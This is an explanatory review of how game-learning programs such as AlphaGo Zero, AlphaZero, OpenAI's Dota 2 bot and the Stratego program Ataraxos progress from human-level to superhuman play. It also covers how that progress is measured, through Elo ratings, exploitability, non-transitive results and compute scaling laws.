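# Do game-playing programs that learn to human level go on to superhuman play, and how can this be checked?

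## What do "human-level" and "superhuman" mean for a program that learns a game?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Games suit the method because the rules determine who has won, and since the early 1990s researchers have used it to train programs for backgammon, Go, chess, poker and dozens of video games. Some of these programs beat every human who plays them. People call such a program "superhuman" and its weaker predecessors "human-level", but both words have several meanings, and good evidence that a program meets one meaning can be poor evidence that it meets another.

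### The parts of a game-learning program

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to illustrate the parts of a program that learns a game. Two players take turns putting X or O on a three-by-three board, three in a row wins, and two careful players always draw. The reward, given when the game ends, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The *policy* is the rule that picks a move in each position. The *value estimate* is the program's prediction of how the game will end from a given position, so +0.8 is a prediction of mostly wins.

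The simplest learner keeps a table with one value estimate per position, initially 0. Its policy is to make the move that leads to the highest entry, with an occasional random move so that it sees positions it would otherwise skip. After each move, it shifts the entry for the earlier position a small fraction of the way towards the entry for the later one. For example, if the earlier entry is 0, the later one is 0.6 and the fraction is a tenth, the earlier entry becomes 0.06. Over many games, these updates carry the final results back to the entries for opening positions.

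In *self-play*, a program learns by playing against a copy or an earlier version of itself. In *imitation learning*, the trainer uses records of other players' games to train the policy to predict their moves, so no opponent is needed. DeepMind's first Go programs learned initially from thousands of human games, whereas their successor began with random moves and played only itself, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*.

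*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before moving, and programmers measure it in positions examined per move, or "visits". A tic-tac-toe program can search every line to the end of the game, so it needs no value estimates. Chess and Go have too many lines for that, so a program searches part of the way and estimates the value of the positions where it stops. A table of all chess positions would not fit in any computer, so a learning program uses a neural network instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a chess, shogi and Go program in which a single network outputs both a probability for every move and a value estimate.

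### Stronger than which humans?

Playing strength usually comes as an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system for American chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For d = 200 the power of ten is about 0.316 and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. For d = 400 it is 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. Only differences enter the formula. A rating therefore has no natural zero and no ceiling, and it means little outside the pool of players whose results produced it. Elo wanted no more than that: *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) quotes his 1961 aim of estimating a player's strength "from his performance in competition with other players".

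"Human-level" covers a wide range of ratings on this scale. The American federation aimed to rate its average club player at about 1500, and Magnus Carlsen's peak on the international list is 2882. The two lists are not strictly comparable, but the gap is well over a thousand points on any reckoning. A program that scores 91% against club players rated 1500 has a rating of 1900 by the formula. Against a champion rated 2850 in the same pool, it should expect less than half a point from a hundred games. If the program wins every game at the club, its rating is unknown, because a lead of 800 points and a lead of 2,000 can both produce a perfect score over a modest number of games.

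Researchers working on Atari video games, the standard test set for reinforcement learning in the 2010s, commonly reported results on a scale where random play is 0% and a particular human baseline is 100%. They described programs above 100% as superhuman. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on the same scale. The median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, then a leading program, had a median of about 200%. When they reset the scale so that the world records were 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in 2 of 58 games.

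The programs' thirty-minute limit seems to explain little of their gap to those records, which people set over hours of play. When Toromanoff and colleagues lifted the limit, under test conditions slightly harsher than the original ones, Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. A later program outscored the old baseline on all 57 games of the usual set, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still does not call it "superhuman", for the same reason.

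"Superhuman" is therefore most defensible when it means only "stronger than the best humans in ordinary matches". *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to support that claim. Generals.io is an online game of territory and hidden armies. The program came first in all ten official weekly standings that overlapped its deployment and under every recalculated rating, and it finished significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. It is superhuman in this sense even though it still loses to people fairly often. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 games overall, but only 69.6% against humans in the upper rating range.

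Where no such record exists, the claim depends on how the program's strength is linked to human ratings. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero trained for Go. One chain of comparisons gave it a rating of 3813 on a public list where the top human was rated 3845, which would mean an expected score of about 45% against that player. Other chains gave different results, and the estimates for the program at 800 visits ranged from the level of the top 300 humans to slightly above the best human.

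### Close to perfect, and hard to exploit

A program that beats all humans may still not play perfectly. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a best result it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved the basic theorem in 1928, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook survey, extends it to games played over many moves, such as chess and Go. Perfect play guarantees this result, which in tic-tac-toe is a draw. The Elo scale doesn't show where perfect play lies, so a program can be rated 500 points above the human champion without anyone knowing how much better it could play.

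A third claim concerns the worst case, in which a fixed policy faces the opponent that does best against it. That opponent's strategy is the *best response*, and the policy's *exploitability* is how much the best response gains beyond the result of perfect play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) express it as the value of the game minus what the policy gets against its best response, averaged over the two seats.

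In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each also averages 0 against perfect play, so a thousand games between them would not reveal the weakness. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player loses the half of the games with rock, ties the quarter with paper and wins the quarter with scissors, for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. An opponent who always played rock would only break even, and one who always played scissors would lose, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 a game.

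Perfect play and zero exploitability are the same thing, but a nearly perfect policy can be as exploitable as a very weak one. Suppose a tic-tac-toe policy is perfect except that, playing O, it answers a corner opening by taking the opposite corner. X then takes a third corner, O has to block, and X takes the last corner, making two threats at once. Only four positions trigger the mistake, one for each corner, and an opponent who always opens in the centre would never beat this policy. Yet a best response playing X wins every game, as it would against a player who resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess: a strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, though the first is clearly better. They suggest also considering how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by measuring how much training an opponent needs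 to learn it.

Closeness to perfect play depends on how often a policy gives something away, and resistance to exploitation depends on how much the worst possible opponent can gain from what it gives away. Games against ordinary opponents are a poor test of either. The clearest evidence comes from poker. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined several programs, including two that had just finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition. Despite those results, all the programs examined were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses only the compulsory bets, which average three quarters of a "big blind" (the larger of the two bets) per hand. The programs that simplified the game by grouping similar hands together lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to their worst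 opponent.

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured both a program's average score and its worst loss. They had 43 programs, most of them old competition entries, play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, in which a program can study its opponent's habits and reveal its own. The uniform player averaged 0 points a match and lost almost nothing to anyone. PhasenBott averaged 232 points, an excellent result, but lost 112 points a match to one of the other programs, so a high average doesn't rule out a serious weakness. Some high scorers have no such weakness against the field. The best entry, Greenberg, averaged 288 and lost less than 4 points a match to any other program. Matches within the field also didn't reveal how badly each program could lose. The worst loss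 to another entry averaged 316 points across the 43 programs, and rose to 420 when Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately.

A program may beat professionals at a game years before any program plays it almost perfectly. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a forum history of poker programs and a weaker source than the papers above, dates superhuman play in limit Texas hold'em to 2015, with a program called Cepheus that was, for practical purposes, unbeatable. It also describes Polaris, a 2007 program that beat a team of six professionals after losing narrowly to two others. The 2015 date is based on near-perfect play, but one could reasonably choose the earlier program based on matches against people.

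### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, but some sets of results don't fit one. Suppose three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each always beats one of the others and always loses to the other, so the results are *non-transitive*. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% score in every pairing, when the actual score is always 0% or 100%. If a second player who always chooses rock joins, paper gets the highest rating, though nobody has changed how they play. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) examines such trios with varying mixtures and finds that a milder form of the problem can exist in the detailed win probabilities even without an obvious cycle.

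Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that non-transitive cycles exist even in tic-tac-toe, and that Go contains one at least 2^1000 strategies long. The strategies in these enormous cycles are weak, and no human would adopt them. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that cycles are most plentiful at middling strength and shrink towards the strongest play, which gives the shape of a spinning top. Records of real chess games fit this conjecture. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most non-transitivity between about 1300 and 1700 Elo.

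That is some reason to trust ratings near the top when the opponents are the usual ones. There is less reason to trust them against unusual opponents, because the chess measurements describe how people play and don't cover opponents that resemble no human player. Wang and colleagues showed that superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents trained only to beat them.

### Three things "generalise" can mean

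"Generalise" causes similar confusion. It can mean that further training keeps making a program stronger, that the finished policy plays well in positions unlike those in its training games, or that the program gets stronger when it can search more.

Improving with training and playing perfectly are separate properties. The tic-tac-toe learner improves with further training, but its entry for any position it has never visited is still the initial 0, so it can only guess in those positions, however many games it has played. A program that searches every line to the end plays perfectly without any training.

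In large games the separation is less clean but still visible. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against their own copy of AlphaZero in Go, and the opponent learned to steer play towards nearly full boards that AlphaZero evaluated as near-certain wins but then lost. Their best guess is that the program, though otherwise strong, had met such boards only at the very start of its self-play and had since lost the ability to predict how they end. The failure depends on computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game. More search made the exploit take much longer to find but did not prevent it. Search also helps greatly in ordinary games. In the ratings that Wang and colleagues assembled, one AlphaZero network is 1,040 points higher at 16,000 visits than at 800, with no further training.

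Skill at one game is also distinct from the ability to transfer that skill to a new game. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network from scratch for each, and their results give no reason to think that the chess network could play Go sensibly.

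## Why expect a program to keep improving past human level?

The tic-tac-toe learner described above receives +1 for a win, whoever the opponent is. Its updates depend on the positions it reaches and who wins, not on how well humans play. The same is true of a program that learns Go from self-play. Its update rule doesn't change when it reaches the world champion's level, so if it stopped improving there, something else would have to be the cause.

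A program that learns by self-play also keeps getting useful opponents. If it trained only against one human champion, it would eventually win every game, and the results would no longer separate its good moves from its bad ones. In self-play the opponent improves at the same pace, so each side still wins about equally often and the result still depends on the moves, at least until nearly every game is a draw.

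### A narrow range to stop in

A related argument is that a program is unlikely to stop within the range of human skill because that range is so narrow. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky (2016) called human-equivalent competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space". He was writing during the five-game match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol. He wrote that AlphaGo had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". DeepMind had set the match date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo was just good enough, so an even match would have been a coincidence. Yudkowsky had said early on that a 3–2 result for either player would surprise him most.

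AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, playing some strange moves, but won the match 4–1. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post. A program can be better than humans in most respects and still have flaws that a human can learn to exploit, and he now thought this stage might last longer than he had assumed.

The argument is stronger the further above human level programs can get. Suppose a chess program has reached a rating of 2500, the champion is at 2850, and the program is equally likely to stop improving at any rating from 2500 to 5000. The chance that it stops short of the champion is 350/2,500, or 14%. If the range extends only to 3000, the chance is 350/500, or 70%. Nobody knows the range for a new game in advance. The argument also doesn't apply to a program whose limit depends on human players, for example because it learns only from their games.

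### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

A reward that allows improvement doesn't explain where the improvement comes from. In AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, it comes from search. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. In each position its neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches. The probabilities determine which lines it looks at first, and the value estimates judge the positions where those lines stop. Moves that turn out well receive more visits.
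3. The program chooses a move according to the visits. It stores the position, the share of visits that each move received and, after the game, the winner.
4. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the stored visit shares, and its value estimates towards the stored results. The updated network then goes back to the first step.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The program searches 1,000 positions, finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later, and ends up with 150 visits for A, 800 for B and 50 for C. Those shares of the visits, 15%, 80% and 5%, become the network's new targets. After enough such examples, the network tends to give moves like B a higher probability before any search, and the next search can look further down those lines.

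Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed nearly the same loop for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. To measure how much one round of the loop improved play, they first trained a network to imitate an ordinary search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Without any lookahead, the network roughly matched that search, winning 87 games out of 162. They then used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 points by the Elo formula. Guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations of the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%, or about 40 points, so the gain from guidance far outweighed the loss of speed. A second network could now learn from a much stronger player than the first one had.

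Silver and Hassabis report that after three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. They attribute these results to the program no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The rise within the 40 days is better evidence of continued improvement than the 100–0 score, because it came from training a single algorithm for longer. The score can't establish continued improvement by itself, since the new program differed in other ways too. For instance, it had one network instead of two and no longer played out fast random games to evaluate positions. The end of the run doesn't indicate a ceiling, since DeepMind retired AlphaGo and moved its staff and hardware to other projects.

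### Why a round should be an improvement

*Policy iteration* alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the Hex program's loop as an approximate version of policy iteration, in which search improves the policy by several moves' worth of lookahead at a time.

The exact version has a short proof. Take any policy, and suppose we know the true value of every position, meaning the average result if both players follow that policy from there. Now let one player switch to always moving to the position with the highest value. If the player switches for the first move only, the average result can't fall, because the highest available value is at least as high as the average value of the moves the old policy would have made. The same reasoning applies to the player's second move, then the third, and so on to the end of the game. The new policy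 therefore scores at least as well against the old one as the old one scored against itself.

A real program meets these conditions only roughly. It uses estimates instead of true values, and if the estimates are wrong in the same way across all the lines it examines, the search can prefer a worse move. The network must then reproduce what the search found. Anthony and colleagues say the rate of improvement depends on how much stronger the search is than the network and how close the next network comes to the search. If the search is 50 points stronger and the next network recovers 40 of them, the program gains 40 points in that round. If the search can't improve on the network's choices, the program gains nothing. That happens when play is perfect, but it can also happen when the improvement is too deep for the search to find. Anthony later asked DeepMind whether the advantage from search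 ever shrank during AlphaGo Zero's training, and got no answer to that question.

The proof also shows only that the new policy does better against the old one, which is little evidence of overall improvement when results are non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, a program could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back, beating its previous version every time without getting any better. As a safeguard, DeepMind replaced the old network only if the new one won at least 55% of the games between them, but every switch in that cycle would have passed this test.

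AlphaGo Zero nevertheless trained smoothly, without keeping old versions as opponents. When readers asked why in a Reddit question session in October 2017, David Silver, who led the research, replied that search improves the policy a great deal before the network learns from it. He said this seemed much more stable than making small direct changes to the network, which can undo earlier progress.

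In the same session, Anthony explained more fully why search might keep training stable. Suppose a program plays badly in some kind of position. Without search, its opponent, which is a copy, learns to head for those positions because it wins there, and the program learns only later that a better defence was available. With search, the program often finds the better defence before the network has learned to aim for the position. He had also ruled out some alternatives for his own program. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games and replaced only 25,000 of them in each round, which might have kept it steady, but his program remained stable even when he rebuilt its whole dataset every time. Search was his best explanation, but he had not tested it directly.

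### Silver's argument that training corrects its own errors

Silver credits reinforcement learning with correcting what he calls AlphaGo's *delusions*, its persistent errors in evaluating some kinds of position. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, he says that his team collected 100 such positions and tried many remedies, and that relying more fully on trial and error finally worked. The later program AlphaZero judged all 100 positions correctly without any special training on them. More training corrected more of the delusions, and when the team restarted from new random weights, the program corrected the same ones in roughly the same order.

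Silver argues that a complex system must be able to find and correct its own errors, because nobody can list them all. A delusion makes a program lose games that it had evaluated as wins. Those losses lower its value estimates, and it learns to play differently. If this process can remove the errors of a strong program, Silver argues, it should also be able to take a program from random play to the highest level possible in the game.

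The 100 correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team chose positions that AlphaGo had got wrong. Suppose two equally strong programs each misjudge 1% of positions, and their errors are unrelated. The second program will get about 99 of every 100 positions that the first misjudges right, though it is no better. To know whether AlphaZero had fewer delusions, one would also need to test both programs on positions chosen because AlphaZero got them wrong. The steady progress within a run is more convincing, since there Silver is comparing a program with its own earlier versions.

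If every run corrects its errors in the same order, two runs that stop at the same stage will probably share many of their remaining errors. A match between them would rarely reveal these errors, because neither program could exploit them. Self-play has the same problem, since both sides use one network. An error loses a game only if play reaches the relevant position and the opponent finds the refutation. Go programs with far more training than any human have still had errors that trained adversaries could exploit.

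Doggers reports in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* that Silver also offered a "falsifiable hypothesis" on a podcast. He predicted that AlphaZero trained with more computing power than was then available would beat the existing system 100–0, that a still larger version would beat that one 100–0 a few years later, and that this would continue for at least the rest of his life.

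This claim is stronger than self-correction requires, and it can't hold for every game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that researchers showed in 2007 that either side can force a draw in draughts (checkers) from the starting position. No later program will beat one that uses their solution, let alone 100 times in a row. A match of 100 draws would refute Silver's prediction about scores, even though the later program might have corrected all its errors.

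### Learning from a teacher that doesn't improve

AlphaGo Zero's network also learns partly by imitation, since it is trained to predict the moves its search selects. But that search gets stronger every round, while a collection of human games stays the same however well a program learns to predict it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) concludes that a program trained on fixed examples can be only as good as its dataset, whereas in self-play "the available data improves automatically as the agent gets better".

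In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on human chess games, and some of the networks outplayed everyone in their training data. The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess site, and trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each network learned only to continue the written record of a game. It was not given a picture of the board, the rules or any ratings. The researchers then rated each network from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, counting a game as lost if the network failed five times to produce a legal move.

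The result depended on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how the program picks from its predicted probabilities. At temperature 1 it plays each move with the probability it predicts for humans, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the programs trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

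At temperature 1 a perfect imitator can't outperform its best teacher, at least in the idealised setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. If k players have average rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, a program that copies the mixture of their moves has average reward

(R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k,

and an average is never larger than its largest term. At low temperature the program in effect takes a vote. Imagine a position where three players each find the right move 40% of the time, and the other 60% of their moves are spread evenly over three different blunders. The right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%, so a program that always makes the most probable move is right every time. If the players all preferred the same blunder, however, the program would make that blunder every time, and would do worse than any of them.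 Zhang and colleagues prove that voting helps when one player makes random errors, and when several players are each skilled in different kinds of position.

Their measurements support this explanation. In positions from games played by the program trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40% on average. Most of the gain came from a few positions where it was large, as expected if voting mainly removes occasional blunders. They also found that the stronger players' games had less variety in common positions, and suggest that this is why the third program didn't improve on its data. The programs' own limits may also be part of the reason, since two of them levelled off near 1500 after learning from quite different players, and all three were small networks that weren't shown the board.

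Zhang and colleagues say that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence that a program can find solutions beyond human experts. It also seems to work only once. If the low-temperature program generated a new set of games, nearly every position in them would be followed by a single move, so a second vote would have nothing left to correct. Unlike voting, search can find a good move that none of the teachers made.

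### Dota 2 and Stratego

OpenAI first trained a program to play the one-on-one version of Dota 2, a video game usually played by teams of five. OpenAI's timeline describes the program's progress in 2017. In early May, a tester better than only about 15% of players said that he was improving faster than the program. It beat him in early June. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional who was better than 99.99% of players. On 7 August it beat three current or former professionals in short matches. It then beat a leading player called Arteezy 10–0 on 9 August and SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, 6–0 on 10 August.

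In about a month, the program went from narrowly beating a semi-professional to beating the best players. Near the end, it improved fast enough for the difference to show in a single player's results. On the day SumaiL lost 6–0 to the program, he beat the previous day's version 2–1, though so few games are only suggestive.

Longer training accounts for only part of this. OpenAI credits new input features, better algorithms and larger scale, and describes its method as self-play with a small amount of "coaching". When a professional won a game with an unusual choice of items, the team added that choice to the ones the program trained with. The team also trained one opening manoeuvre separately. The program also made an error of the kind that Silver has in mind. Two days after the first professional matches, the latest version began losing a lot of health in the opening, apparently to bait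 its opponent, another copy of itself. With further self-play, the program learned how to answer the bait, and the problem went away. But players at a public event, who made more than 1,000 attempts to beat the program by any means, found three types of exploit that self-play had not removed.

The most recent case is Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an opposing piece's identity only when that piece fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos, which played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85%. The match took place in July 2025 and the paper appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*, according to Clubic's *Après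 les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

The conditions favoured Niemeijer. He knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it, and received an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos also won 38 games and lost 2 against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Stratego is a hard test for the self-play argument because it resembles rock-paper-scissors. Good players must be unpredictable, and a program that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving. Ataraxos sampled moves directly from its network in its 163 million training games and searched only when it played real opponents, so its stability can't come from the mechanism that Silver and Anthony described.

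Sokota and colleagues instead used a penalty that pulls the policy towards random play and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. They allowed large changes early in training, then reduced the penalty and the size of the updates together. When they lowered the penalty too slowly, the program remained weak. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, but then became predictable and lost much of its ability to learn, and it often became easy to exploit. The same reward and the same self-play can therefore lead to continued improvement or to an early halt, depending on how quickly the penalty and the updates are reduced.

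Measurements by Sokota and colleagues suggest that self-play matters more to their Stratego program than its second network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The move-choosing network was rated 2095 without any search and 2218 with the full search. When the researchers replaced the second network's guesses with guesses suited to an opponent who moves at random, the rating was still 2148. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which excerpts Ars Technica's report of the result, instead describes the second network as the program's key advantage.

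The search normally stays close to the policy that the network has learned. When Sokota and colleagues removed that restriction, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The search had found moves that worked well against the network's own play but badly against other opponents, which the proof of policy improvement does not rule out.

### Training for longer or changing the algorithm

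Programs can pass the best humans in days or weeks, but computers took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion in draughts, from 1956 to 1994, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress. The end date is generous, since the program Chinook had only drawn six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, when he withdrew because of illness. The group warns that its main source, Wikipedia, contains discrepancies.

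Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross this range, from before 1987 to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in 2017, but they played only three games, so Grace also considers the next version of AlphaGo, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of about 360 points. If the earlier version could have won 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should have been his equal. This assumes that results between two versions of AlphaGo carry over to a human opponent.

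These decades don't contradict Yudkowsky's week in January, because they start at beginner level, whereas he meant the much narrower range around the best players. They also cover a whole field's work from 1956 to 1994, when people wrote new programs, invented new methods and bought faster computers, rather than the training of a single program. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol, but it relied on search methods, neural networks and hardware that had taken those decades to develop. The field's slow progress is therefore no sign that a particular program will stall, and earlier programs wouldn't necessarily have overtaken humans with more training just because the field eventually did.

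Stratego allows a more direct comparison because two self-play programs have played it. DeepMind's 2022 program, DeepNash, trained on about 5.5 billion games, more than thirty times as many as Ataraxos. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and Sokota and colleagues report that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepNash's code no longer worked. DeepNash had the same reward for winning, played opponents that improved along with it, and went through a training run that would have cost millions of dollars, but it still finished below the best humans.

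## Does measured improvement continue, and where does it stop?

The two Stratego programs can't show how strength usually depends on the amount of training. To measure that, researchers train many programs of one design with different amounts of computing ("compute", counted in arithmetic operations) and compare their ratings. The clearest results come from games small enough for a perfect player to exist, because researchers then know how much improvement is possible.

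### Hex, up to perfect play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He chose Hex because the board can grow without any change to the rules. He trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved a total of 2,800 copies during training. Each pair of copies for the same board size played 1,024 games, with each copy playing each colour in half of them.

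The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its Elo rating to zero and gave every imperfect program a negative rating. A program rated −400 should score about 9% against perfect play. His best programs scored about evenly with MoHex over 128 games.

For each board, Jones then took the best rating that any program had reached with each amount of training compute. At first the rating stays flat at the level of random play. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and goes flat again at zero, the rating of perfect play. During the climb, ten times more compute adds about 510 points on all seven board sizes. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. When Jones fitted the curves to small boards only, they predicted the results on larger boards well, and the predictions improved as he added more sizes.

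A program rated −800 on the 9×9 board should score 1% against perfect play, which is rated zero. With ten times the compute, the line gives a rating of −800 + 510 = −290, or a score of 16%. Reaching perfect play should take 10^(800/510) = 10^1.57, or about 37 times the original compute. With a hundred times the compute, the line gives −800 + 1,020 = +220, which is impossible because no player can outscore perfect play when both sides take each colour equally often. Jones's formula avoids this error by cutting the line off at zero, but he knew where to cut it only because MoHex plays perfectly on this board, and nobody knows where the cutoff should be for Go or chess.

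The straight line tracks the best rating across networks of different sizes, not the learning curve of any single program. Each network improves for a while and then levels off, and the small ones level off far below perfect play. The best rating keeps rising because larger networks improve past the level where smaller ones stop. More training therefore has to come with a larger network, or the improvement will end early.

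Jones also varied how far the finished programs searched. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training made up for about 15 times less search, so a program with that extra training could play equally well while examining about 4 positions per move instead of 64. He had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training. His explanation for the rough balance is that search only has to improve one move in one position, whereas training has to improve play everywhere.

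In a recent chess program, each tenfold increase in search improved play by less than the one before. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network from random play in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. It was rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. The gains may have shrunk partly because the two largest settings ran searches in parallel, which makes each search less effective. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish at fixed search limits, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings.

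### The same pattern at a different slope

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every placement. They trained each network six times from different random starts. Ratings again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If two programs use amounts of compute C₁ and C₂, each with the best network size for its budget, the first one's expected score is

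1/(1 + (C₂/C₁)^0.55).

For ten times the compute, this is 78%, a gain of 220 points. The exponent was the same for both games.

In Connect Four, the trend with network size held until programs came within 10 points of a perfect solver. In Pentago, programs also levelled off near the top. Neumann and Gros compared them with a nearly perfect player, which they built from their best network, ten times the usual search and a database of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

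They also confirmed that a network's rating approaches a limit as training continues. The limit depended on the network's size and was about 350 points higher for a network ten times larger. With ten times more compute, the best choice was to make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more games.

It is unclear why Hex programs gain 510 points from the same increase. Neumann and Gros suggest that the games may differ in kind, or that the gap may arise because Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. For comparison, suppose two players each draw one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with n draws beats one with m draws with probability n/(n + m). This matches the Elo formula if a player with n draws is rated 400 × log₁₀(n), which means that ten times the compute adds exactly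 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for judging how efficiently AI agents use compute. The Hex programs improved faster than random sampling would, and the Connect Four and Pentago programs improved more slowly.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extended the method to two single-player video games: Starpilot, a shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. To compare two programs, they had both attempt the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per factor of ten in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Unlike most earlier researchers, they tested their predictions on training runs with ten times more compute. They then used the fitted rules to plan a Craftax run with a hundred times more compute, and that run set a new record.

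The average game score could not be predicted in this way. These ratings also count only which program did better, not by how much. A program that scores 33 on every level where its rival scores 32 wins every comparison, so a large gain in rating can be a small gain in play. Even the compute trend was not fully regular, since over one range of budgets in Craftax the best network size fell as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues connect this to "ray interference", in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on the others, and argue against expecting such scaling laws in every environment.

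### When larger networks play worse

How often each position occurs may help explain why improvement is so regular. If both players in Connect Four choose at random among its seven columns, each position after one move appears in a seventh of games, and each sequence of two moves in a forty-ninth. A position after k moves therefore appears in about one game in 7^k and ranks about 7^k-th in frequency. This roughly inverse relationship between frequency and rank is called Zipf's law. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that positions from trained programs' games follow nearly the same law.

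The networks' value estimates were most accurate for the most common positions. This is surprising, because common positions come early in the game and take an ordinary search program the longest to solve. Larger networks were more accurate overall. Neumann and Gros compare these results with a theory of language models in which networks learn the most frequent tasks first and larger networks also learn less frequent ones. If the task frequencies follow a power law, improvement with network size should follow one too.

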